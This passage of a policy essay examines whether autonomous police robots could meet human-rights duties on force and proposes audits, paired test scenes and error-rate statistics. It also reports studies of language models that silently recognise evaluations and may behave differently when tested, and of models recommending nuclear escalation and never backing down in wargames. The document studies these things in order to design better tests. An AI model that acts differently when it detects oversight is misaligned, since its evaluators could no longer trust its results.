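Heyns acknowledged that this possibility would "haunt the debate". He answered that the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere biological survival, but most of the eight would presumably rather live. A better answer is that police would seldom have to choose between an autonomous machine and an unaided officer. An officer who sees the machine's assessment before deciding might prevent most of the same mistakes, just as Heyns's judge could consult a computer. That depends on the officer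 having time to decide and being willing to disagree with the machine.

#### Mercy

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object even to machines that follow the law of hostilities better than people do. The law permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not require them to, so it leaves room for mercy. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who could have shot down a crippled Allied bomber in December 1943 but instead escorted it to safety. A machine set to use all the force the law allows would have destroyed the bomber.

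This argument is much weaker in policing. If an officer can spare an attacker without endangering anyone, shooting him is unnecessary and already unlawful. If sparing him would cause the nurse's death, few people would call it mercy. Officers have more room for mercy in minor cases. An officer who is entitled to drag a hungry shoplifter to a police car might buy him a sandwich instead, which a machine that enforced the law to its limits would never do.

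#### Less-lethal force

Heyns was writing about killing, but in the same article he suggests that the term "autonomous weapons" should also cover machines with less-lethal weapons, because they raise some of the same issues. Not all of his reasons apply equally to these machines. He argues that machines cannot grasp mortality, that each life is irreplaceable, and that the way a life ends affects its meaning. These arguments have little force against a drone with pepper spray if the person sprayed survives.

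His objection to treating people as objects carries over better. A drone that sprays a protester because a score has passed a threshold treats her as an object to be moved. But a turnstile also blocks people without understanding them, and hardly anyone feels degraded by it. The difference is probably how much the machine hurts, whether it singles someone out, and whether the person can do anything about it. On that view, dignity is a serious objection to an autonomous electric-shock device, a weaker one to a robot that blocks a doorway, and no objection to a locked gate.

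#### Is this about compliance at all?

The objection based on dignity is mostly separate from the question of whether a learned policy can meet the duties on force. Human Rights Watch says that its concerns about dignity would remain even if a machine never hit the wrong person. On this view, a machine could choose the least harmful option, keep reassessing the situation and stop in time, and still wrong the person it shocked. Evidence about whether a learned policy meets the duties would therefore neither answer the objection nor support it.

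The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary" killing, and Heyns follows Asaro in arguing that killing without a deliberate human decision is always arbitrary. If courts accepted this, the law would require a human decision in addition to necessity and proportionality. Support for the argument varies between treaties. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains an explicit right to dignity, but Heyns finds only a passing reference to dignity in the Covenant and no such right in the European Convention. General Comment 36 mentions compassion, which supports his argument, but it also leaves room for a lawful autonomous weapon.

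Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that these machines also wrong the officers they replace. He reasons that people develop moral judgement by using it, so handing hard decisions to machines would weaken officers' ability to bear responsibility and infringe their freedom of thought. The worry about losing skill is reasonable, but the legal claim is much harder to accept, because officers who may not decide when to fire are still free to think.

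### The argument for machines

1. Officers sometimes use force because they fear for their own lives.
2. A robot has no life to defend, so it can wait, retreat or absorb an attack.
3. Therefore the police would use less force if they sent robots instead of officers.
4. Therefore the police should let robots decide when to use force.

Heyns reports the military version of this argument and associates it with Ronald Arkin, who built the ethical governor. It holds that a frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is an enemy may shoot at once, while a robot can move closer to find out and fire only if fired at. The police version is stronger, because a police robot is not allowed to shoot even when fired at if nothing else is in danger.

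Saxon agrees that a suspect who threatens only a machine gives no grounds for lethal force. He also argues that human rights law should require police to use an autonomous weapon if it could reduce the need for lethal force, though he thought the machines of 2016 could not make the necessary judgements. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argues more generally that a robot that can deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas or a stun grenade, so it is troubling if the police choose to kill with it.

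#### Fear and restraint

The third premise assumes that removing fear changes nothing else. Human Rights Watch objects that robots would also lack the natural reluctance to hurt people. It adds that even hardened troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and that a dictator with robots would not have to worry about such refusals. Designers could reply that fixed limits on force can replace reluctance. This is a fair answer in a state that obeys the law, but not under a dictator, who would choose the limits.

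Robots might also lead the police to use force more often. Heyns warned the UN in 2014 that officers may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to consider whether the force is excessive, according to Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014). An officer who would have talked to a drunk man for half an hour might send in a drone with pepper spray, because it puts no colleague at risk. The robot would then prevent some shootings but cause a larger number of minor injuries.

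#### What autonomy adds

The fourth premise does not follow from the first three, even if they are true. A remotely operated robot has no life to defend either, and its operator is safe in another building. The Future of Life Institute argued in a comment on the Dallas robot that the accountability problems of autonomous weapons do not arise when a person controls the machine throughout.

In an invented example, officers deal with 1,000 armed standoffs a year and shoot someone in 20 of them. In 12 of the shootings, only officers were in danger. In the other eight, the suspect was about to kill somebody else.

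| Who or what confronts the suspect | Shootings to protect police | Shootings to protect others |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 12 | 8 |
| Remotely operated armed robot | 0 | Up to 8 |
| Autonomous armed robot | 0 | Up to 8 |
| Unarmed robot, with no armed officers nearby | 0 | 0 |

Both armed robots prevent the same 12 shootings, so autonomy adds nothing there. It could make a difference in the other eight cases, because a remote operator may take three seconds to respond and a robot might need only a third of a second. But the suspect in those cases is attacking someone else, so it hardly matters that the robot can wait or absorb an attack. The argument for autonomy in those cases therefore depends on speed, and it works only if a machine can correctly identify a lethal threat in a fraction of a second. The argument from inability is strongest when there is no time for a second look.

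The unarmed robot prevents all 20 shootings but may leave some of the eight victims unprotected. It could save others by blocking the attacker or giving them time to run. A police force could also keep armed officers in reserve for cases where the robot can't protect the victim, which would combine most of the benefits of the robot and armed officers.

Lieblich describes one case in which a robot might have something like a life to defend. A rescue robot is carrying someone out of danger when an attacker tries to destroy it, and the passenger will die if he succeeds. Force used to protect the robot would then also protect the passenger. Lieblich accepts this in principle but thinks recognising such a situation in practice would take considerable discretion.

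The argument therefore gives good reasons to use unarmed and remotely operated robots in standoffs. It gives very little support to autonomous force.

### The argument from organisation

1. Human rights law places its duties on the state.
2. A state can meet a duty by dividing the work among people and machines.
3. Therefore police may lawfully use a machine that could not meet the duties alone.

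Human officers do not meet all of these duties alone either. In the Finnish siege, psychiatrists and relatives supplied information, negotiators talked to the man, and a senior officer authorised the shot at his leg. In Olomouc, the nurses knew that P.Z. was ill and medicated, but the officers with the taser did not learn this in time. A well-organised system might do better than the Olomouc response even if its robot could only hold a door and relay a doctor's voice.

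Spagnolo says the state's duty would require anyone supervising a machine to stop it if they notice an immediate risk to someone's life. If nobody is supervising the machine, the state would have to constantly monitor whether it is working properly and actively review the machines it owns. Spagnolo thinks requiring states to examine machines from the start of development would burden them too heavily. That limit is hard to accept for a learned policy, because its developers settle much of its behavior during training, and a police force that starts its review on delivery may find little it can change.

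#### The part that nobody can plan away

The second premise is true of most of the work but doubtful for one part, in which someone or something has to judge whether a particular person is dangerous now. *McCann* shows that a state can violate the right to life through bad planning even when the soldiers who fire are blameless, but it does not show that good planning can justify shooting someone who is no threat. The soldier who killed Petros Kakoulli would have been just as wrong if his superiors had prepared for months.

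If a person makes that judgement each time, the system has human authorisation, and most critics of autonomous weapons would have far fewer objections. If the machine makes it, the argument from inability applies again, but the machine no longer has to negotiate, know anyone's medical history or decide whether the police should be there. For example, a commander might approve force against one hostage-taker, and the machine would only have to detect whether he was still pointing his gun at the hostage. Showing that a machine can do this is much easier than showing that it can replace an officer.

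Dividing the work also makes it easier to avoid blame. Heyns warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. The European Court can hold the state responsible without finding an individual guilty, which partly answers his concern but leaves unclear whether an operator is expected to question the machine or merely watch it. Saxon proposes that legislatures debate how people and machines should share these decisions and write the answer into law. He also warns that the faster a machine decides, the less human judgement can influence it, so a police force cannot add an operator to a very fast system and assume that she is in control.

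### Empirical, legal and moral disagreements

Some of these disputes are factual. Researchers can measure how well a particular machine interprets behaviour, whether it recognises situations missing from its training, and whether it calms or frightens people. They can also test whether police who have robots use less force overall or merely use it more often in minor cases. Tests could disprove, but never prove, the claim that machines will never interpret people's behaviour as well as humans do.

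The legal disputes concern what the existing texts mean. Courts have yet to decide whether a killing is arbitrary whenever no person made the decision, or whether training a policy in advance unlawfully fixes an official's discretion. The law also does not settle how much of the judgement about a particular suspect a state may assign to a machine. A court ruling or a treaty could answer these questions without any new findings about the technology.

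The disagreement over dignity is mainly moral. Someone who thinks a machine's decision to kill degrades its victim can accept every test result and still object, while someone who cares only about preventing deaths will ask why eight people should die for that principle. States could adopt either view in a treaty, but that would not establish which one is right.

Human Rights Watch argues from both inability and dignity, and better machines would overcome only the objection from inability. Technical progress could weaken Lieblich's position more, because his objection depends on machines being unable to examine their own reasoning.

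## Testing a system against the duties

General Comment 36 does not set out how a state could establish that an autonomous weapon complies with the right to life. A police force could try to establish this by first auditing the planning behind the system, then testing its behaviour in staged encounters, and finally monitoring a small deployment in which a person still approves each use of force.

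Courts already examine how police planned an operation, though usually after somebody has died. Trainers and researchers also test officers in simulators, sometimes with pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. It is a new proposal to apply these methods to an autonomous system before it hurts anyone, with fixed conditions under which the system fails. Most of the measures below and the rules for withdrawing a system are also new proposals.

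### Auditing the planning

An auditor can test a system on each subject that the European Court examines in a police operation. A single failure in this table should stop the project until someone fixes it, because a good first-aid plan cannot make up for an unlawful threshold for force.

| Subject | What the auditor inspects | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Training data, and what dispatchers can enter | Nobody compared the data with real encounters, or a dispatcher's doubt cannot reach the machine |
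| Alternatives | The written reasons for choosing this machine | Nobody considered an unarmed or remotely operated one |
| Rules | The threshold for force in the running software | The software permits force that the written policy forbids |
| Training | The reward, or the examples the machine imitates | Unlawful force scores better than waiting or talking |
| Equipment | Tests of the weapon and its off switch | Nobody has measured a safe distance or the delay in stopping |
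| Command | The approval record for each software version | An engineer can change when force begins without a senior officer's approval |
| Medical help | The plan for treating people the machine injures | The machine could use force where no help would arrive in time |

If an audit does not define what counts as failing, a supplier could pass it just by submitting documents. In *From Weapons to Events*, a study of computer vision for British police, Mustafa and Husain (2026) point out that existing accountability frameworks call for audits and documentation but do not specify how to measure a system's performance.

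Auditors should be independent of the supplier and should examine the software as well as the manual. For example, they could have a dispatcher enter "possible gun" and check what probability the robot receives. They should also confirm that the system keeps the records investigators would need after a shooting. But even a carefully designed robot may fail to notice that a man has dropped his knife, and only a test of its behaviour can reveal that failure.

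### Scenes that differ in one fact

Testers can find out whether a machine responds to a fact by running the same scene twice and changing only that fact. James, James and Vila (2016) used this method in *The Reverse Racism Effect* to study whether a suspect's race affects when officers shoot. They filmed professional actors in closely matched scenes. In both scenes of one pair, a man restrains a woman holding a baby at the bottom of a staircase, shouts the same words, and draws a gun at the same point. The main difference is the couple's race.

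The method would work equally well for facts that should change a decision about force.

| Scene | Fact that changes | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| A man threatens a nurse with a knife | He drops it | Stop using force, or not start |
| A driver reaches under his seat | He raises both hands, empty | Hold back and keep talking |
| A robot is about to fire at an attacker | A bystander steps behind him | Move, or choose something that cannot hit the bystander |
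| A woman walks towards a cordon | She cannot hear the order to stop | Try a light, a gesture or an officer |

A robot facing a deaf woman may be able to observe only that she does not react. It passes the test if it tries another way of reaching her and fails if it treats her lack of response as a threat. Testers also need pairs of scenarios that differ only in a detail that should not affect the robot's behaviour, such as the colour of a phone case or of a person's skin. They should also vary when a person drops a knife, because a robot that plans in blocks of actions may react more slowly at some points in its cycle than at others.

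Staged scenes are already a common way to assess people. *Assessing law enforcement officer skills in Crisis Intervention Team (CIT) research* lists aviation, medicine and social work among the professions besides policing that use them. Police simulators usually project films onto a large screen and give officers a modified handgun that records the time of each shot. *Identifying psychophysiological indices of expert vs. novice performance in deadly force judgment* describes a set of 60 films, in 35% of which nothing justifies deadly force. A robot with depth sensors would detect only a flat surface, so it would need either a computer simulation or live actors, with a harmless light in place of its weapon.

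Live actors vary from one performance to the next. In *Considering Objective and Subjective Measures for Police Use of Force Evaluation*, researchers held practice sessions so that the actors would treat every officer alike. But an actor who follows a fixed script cannot show whether anyone calmed him down. Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *A Reasonable Officer*, sent 122 Canadian officers to deal with a man who held a knife to his own throat. He eventually threw the knife down no matter how well the officer talked to him, and later he pulled out a gun. With a script like this, a robot that provokes people would score as well as one that calms them. Testing de-escalation would therefore require rules for how actors respond to the machine, such as growing more agitated when it comes within three metres.

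### What to measure

Before the tests, a panel of experienced officers and lawyers should write down which responses would be acceptable in each scene. After the tests, the panel should mark on the video when the threat began and ended. Testers could then calculate five measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to stop | Seconds from the end of the threat until force first stops |
| Force after the threat ends | All the force applied after that moment, such as seconds of current or number of shots |
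| Lesser options skipped | Share of uses of force in which a milder available option was likely to work |
| Needless escalation | Share of scenes requiring no force in which the machine used it, or made the person more dangerous |
| Failure to protect | Share of preventable attacks in which the victim was hurt |

A system's time to stop can hide a failure. If a robot switches off its current 0.3 seconds after a man drops his knife, then shocks him again for five seconds, its time to stop is excellent, but it has applied 5.3 seconds of force after the threat ended. Averages can hide failures too. If the robot stops in 0.3 seconds in 99 trials and takes a minute in the hundredth, its average is about 0.9 seconds, which looks tolerable. Testers should therefore report the slowest results as well.

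Judging whether a milder option would have worked is partly a matter of opinion. In the Canadian study, eight experienced trainers scored the videos in pairs, and another trainer settled disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs reached about 0.75 on two scoring systems but only 0.52 on the third. A small difference between two robots on this measure may therefore reflect who did the scoring.

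#### A machine that never acts

A robot that stood still whatever happened would score perfectly on the first four measures because it would never use force. But it would also let the man with the knife reach the nurse.

According to the review *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, studies of officers sort each decision into one of four outcomes, based on whether the suspect was armed and whether the officer shot. They count both shooting an unarmed suspect and failing to shoot an armed one as errors. A test for a police robot needs to cover more options, because the robot might protect someone in danger by closing a door instead of shooting.

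Suppose a test has 100 scenes. In 80 of them no force is necessary, and in the other 20 someone will be hurt unless the machine intervenes.

| Machine | Needless force (of 80) | Victims hurt (of 20) | Scenes handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Always uses force | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Acts selectively | 4 | 3 | 93% |

A system's overall score is a poor guide to whether it protects people. If one test scene in five contains an attack, a machine that never acts scores 80% while protecting nobody. If only one scene in 1,000 contained an attack, as might be true on the street, the same machine would score 99.9%. The test therefore needs a separate pass mark for failure to protect.

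Testers should leave out attacks that nothing could have prevented. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites an experiment in which suspects took an average of 0.36 seconds to raise a gun and fire, slightly less than officers already aiming at them needed to respond. It would also be unfair to fail an unarmed robot for not stopping a gunman if armed officers were beside it. The test should then cover the robot and the officers together.

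### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 independent trials without a single unlawful use of force. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

If a robot has probability *p* of failing each trial, its chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials support a failure rate below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean trials. If the robot fails once during testing, the testers need about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

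The trials also have to be independent. A supplier could take 100 scenes and produce 30 versions of each by changing the lighting and the actors' coats. If the robot always did the same thing in every version of a scene, the supplier would really have run only 100 trials. Even with no failures, that would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on variations of 151 invented scenarios about nuclear policy. It calculated results scenario by scenario, so that thousands of similar prompts were not counted as independent evidence.

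#### When most alarms are false

Most people who ignored the order at the police cordon were harmless, and when threats are rare, most people flagged by even a very good detector can be harmless too. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a lethal threat, and a detector catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Of 100,000 people, 100 are threats, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless people, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

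An alarm that is right 9% of the time is a good reason for an officer to look, but it cannot justify force by itself. For 90% of alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 9,000. To support that rate, testers would need about 27,000 trials with harmless people and no false alarms.

A test with too many armed people would hide the problem. In the study by James and colleagues, 56% of the scenes involved an armed suspect. At that rate, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Testers need plenty of armed suspects to measure how often the machine misses one, but they should recalculate the share of alarms that are false using the rate of threats where the machine will operate.

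### How officers perform

Officers make many mistakes in simulators. In the scene with the suicidal man, 27% made at least one error with lethal force. They shot him while he was threatening only himself, or shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them and said he or she was filming. The officers' average score for the whole encounter was 59%. Their heart rates peaked at an average of about 150 beats a minute during the most dangerous part, so the scene was evidently stressful even though nobody could die.

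In the matched films, 80 officers from Spokane, Washington, shot unarmed suspects in 56 of 661 scenes, or about 8%. They took a little over a second on average to shoot armed suspects. *Decision Making Under Fire*, by tacticalscience, summarises another simulator study in which the suspect shot first nearly 30% of the time. Officers in that study shot too soon in 9% of cases and hit a victim in about 4%.

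Simpler tasks produce fewer errors. Police1's *Can cops really avoid ‘extra’ shots?* describes Lewinski's experiments, in which officers had to pull a trigger when certain lights came on. They fired wrongly 3% of the time in one test and 8% in a harder one, and failed to fire when they should have about 1% of the time. Having to judge which lights counted roughly doubled their average time to start shooting, from 0.25 to 0.56 seconds. The article infers that the risk of such errors in complex shootings is nearly 10%, but an experiment with coloured lights cannot support that figure.

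Researchers choose difficult scenes, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary police work. A robot that shot 5% of the unarmed people in the Spokane films would have done better than the officers, but the same rate on patrol would be catastrophic. A fair comparison requires testing officers and machines on the same scenes, which no published study seems to have done.

### Existing tests of language models

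No existing benchmark tests whether a machine can meet the duties that govern police use of force, though several cover part of the problem. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) wrote 75 questions based on Korean police manuals and compared three commercial models' answers with reference answers. The models did poorly, especially on facts. However, the questions concern procedure, so a model could state the rule on firearms correctly and still misjudge when to fire. Lee and colleagues began with 15 ways of scoring an answer and kept the five that best matched officers' views of its quality. They did not keep harmlessness, which a test of force would have to rank near the top.

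*DeEscalWild* (2026) is a benchmark for automated de-escalation training, in which the learner is an officer and the machine uses no force.

Mustafa and Husain tested whether AI can describe what happens in police body-camera footage. On 27 public recordings from Britain, 13.6% of the events reported by the best system had no support in the footage. It also attributed 27.7% of remarks to the wrong speaker. A robot that made this mistake might attribute a victim's cry of "he's got a knife" to the attacker. The recordings lasted only 118 minutes, and most came from news outlets, so they over-represent serious incidents. The researchers also reported results separately for long recordings and noisy audio, where every system did worse. Tests of police robots should report separate results for darkness, rain and crowds.

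*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring reassessment. It uses invented cases about matters such as payments and call recording, and scores the decision a model has in force as new information arrives. The results depend partly on network delay, which would also matter for a robot whose model runs in a distant data centre. The paper warns that a good score does not show that a system is ready to control real decisions.

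#### Escalation in simulated wars

Researchers have studied escalation mainly in military crises. Jensen and colleagues asked eight leading models to advise a state facing a crisis, changing the state or adding sentences about the danger while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. When asked the same question five times with the options in random order, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A police robot that passed a scene once might therefore fail it on the next attempt, so testers should repeat every scene.

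*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same fictional conflict in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a game. A model's refusal to answer a direct question is therefore weak evidence of how it will act when it controls a robot.

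The models also had trouble backing down. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they never made even a symbolic concession when losing a simulated nuclear crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which none of the five models de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Police officers calm people partly by giving ground, so these results are a reason to test whether a model will do so. They are not evidence that it will refuse, because police lose very little by letting a frightened man keep his distance, while a state that yields in a war may lose territory.

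### From the simulator to the street

Three million trials with live actors would be impossible, so most testing would have to be done in simulation. For robots that handle objects, simulation is now good at predicting which control policy will do best. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies' results in a simulator with their results on real robots and found a correlation of 0.989, where 1 is perfect.

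Simulated failure rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. The correlation would be 1 if eight robots each failed ten times as often in reality as in simulation. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that policies scored slightly higher in its simulator than in the real world. A gap like this hardly matters to an engineer choosing the better of two policies, but it matters a great deal to a police force that has promised fewer than one failure in 1,000.

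*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correlation between simulated and real results becomes unstable when the policies are about equally good, and recommends also checking how badly the simulator misranks them. Individual trials are even harder to predict. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explains that one simulated attempt may be a poor guide to a real attempt from the same starting position, so it averaged 20 simulated attempts from points within a two-centimetre square. A simulator may therefore be able to estimate how often a robot would hurt someone but not predict who would be hurt.

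These experiments involved objects, which do not get frightened as people do. Police simulators do involve people, but there is little evidence that they predict real decisions. *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training*, a review of research on police training, found no empirical validation of simulators for decisions about force. Some laboratory tasks are also too simple. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* used a task in which participants were supposed to shoot whenever the person had a gun. The researchers acknowledge that officers on the street have to keep assessing the threat, and that a gun is only one factor. A robot could score perfectly on this task by shooting every armed person, including those who were surrendering.

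The best evidence of a link between test performance and force used on the street comes from the Chicago training trial. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) gave officers surveys, written scenarios and simulator exercises four months after the course. Trained officers were more likely to change their response as a situation changed, and they used less non-lethal force on the street over the same four months. The course evidently affected both, which is encouraging, but the trial does not show that an officer with a high simulator score will use less force, let alone that a robot will.

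### Systems that recognise a test

A system may behave better in a test than on the street because it recognises the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of the language model Claude. When researchers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one. But the newer version mentioned this unprompted in only 2.3% of tests, compared with 11.0% for the older one. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will therefore miss many cases in which it recognises a test.

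Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect this silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they used to read its internal state could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The model used the sign on almost all questions from a general-knowledge exam but on only 5% of prompts from a standard set of harmful requests. This suggests that scenes resembling ordinary police work would be harder to recognise as tests than multiple-choice questions about force.

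Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much the same as before. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a safety assessment because the model seemed to detect that it was being evaluated. A robot with no language model could also behave differently in tests than on duty, without any intention to deceive, if its training included the test building and the same few actors.

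Police forces should run some tests unannounced, in real stations, with actors the system has never encountered. They should also compare how the system behaves in tests with how it behaves on patrol. A large difference would mean the test results are unreliable, whether or not anyone could explain it.

### Differences between groups

A system can have a low overall error rate and still fail often with a small group. If only 30 of the 3,000 clean trials involved deaf people, the results would support only the claim that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 10 encounters with them. A police force that wanted the same assurance for ten different groups would need 3,000 clean trials with each.

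The Spokane study shows why testers should not assume which group a system will treat worse. Officers shot unarmed white suspects in 14% of scenes and unarmed Black suspects in 1%. James and colleagues report roughly a threefold difference in odds, but by their counts the odds of being shot were about 22 times as high for the white suspects. Almost all the officers associated Black people with weapons in a separate picture-sorting test, yet their scores did not predict whom they shot. Likewise, testers could not tell how a machine behaves from finding a biased association inside its network.

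The result may not hold in real encounters. Each officer saw at most seven films of unarmed white suspects and five of unarmed Black ones, so one confusing film could have strongly affected the result. The researchers also cite an analysis of police shootings in Philadelphia that suggests misperception is a particular problem for unarmed Black people. They think the Spokane officers hesitated out of worry about the consequences of shooting a Black suspect. A machine would not hesitate for that reason, and any bias it has will come from its data and design.

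Such bias can begin before any decision about force. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) describes an earlier robot algorithm that was less likely to label pictures of Black people as "human". A police robot with that fault might fail to notice someone in danger or a bystander in its line of fire. Testers can look for the fault by having different people act out the same scene, but they have to record which demographic groups those people belong to. Mustafa and Husain's annotators did not label race, gender or age in the body-camera footage, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from using the labels to find differences between groups.

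### A limited deployment

Staged tests leave so much uncertainty, so a system that passes them should first be used in a few places, with a person approving each use of force. The system would record each time it would have used force by itself. This would provide evidence about its decisions while someone could still overrule them.

Police can use a system widely without anyone monitoring it. Mustafa and Husain also built a tool that identifies knives from photographs, which forces across Britain have used, including in a national campaign against knife crime. They report that nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. They also cite two American police departments that routinely used AI to analyse body-camera audio without anyone assessing its accuracy.

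Counting injuries would reveal too little in a small trial. Suppose a robot would wrongly use force in one encounter in 200, and its operators stop 19 out of 20 of these mistakes. In 1,000 encounters, it would make about five mistakes, but there would be a 78% chance that nobody was wrongly hurt. The police should therefore report every near miss, such as a request to shock someone who proved harmless, or a discharge that a person had to cut short. Officers and the public should also be able to report near misses, because the robot's log will omit whatever its sensors missed.

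The police should decide in advance what would end the trial. They should withdraw the system if

- it uses force without approval or ignores a command to stop
- it seriously injures someone who was not a threat
- it wrongly requests force clearly more often on patrol than in the tests, or more often against one group than another
- its operators cannot explain a serious near miss from the records.

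Withdrawal should cover every machine that runs the same software, since they probably share the fault. A software update that could change how the system uses force should send it back to the staged tests, because the system passed the earlier trials with a different version.

A limited deployment cannot show that a machine makes good decisions about lethal force. The 2,070 officers in the Chicago trial were involved in only 20 incidents of lethal force in a year, too few for the researchers to detect any effect of the training. A dozen robots might go for years without facing such a decision.

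### Who sets the acceptable error rate

Engineers can estimate how often a system will wrongly hurt someone, but they have no special authority to decide how often is acceptable. The supplier has an interest in a high limit, and so does a police force that has already bought the machines. An elected body should set the limit, after public hearings where the people most likely to encounter the machines can speak. San Francisco's supervisors made a similar decision when they voted on armed robots, though they did not have to consider an error rate.

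Those who set the limit on wrongful harm should choose it before anyone sees the test results, or they may adjust it to match whatever the system achieved. They should also express it as a number of people, because a rate can make the harm sound small. In a city where machines handle 50,000 encounters a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean wrongly hurting 50 people annually. They should set a separate limit for failures to protect victims, so that a supplier cannot offset a needless shooting with a rescue.

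Matching human officers is a reasonable minimum, but a system should aim higher, because matching them would still permit it to repeat mistakes that better sensors could prevent. A remotely operated robot might do better than both human officers and an autonomous system. Public approval would not make any particular shooting lawful, and a court could find a violation even if the system had stayed within its error limit. Legislators who think that no error is acceptable should refuse the system outright, because no number of trials without errors can show that its error rate is zero.
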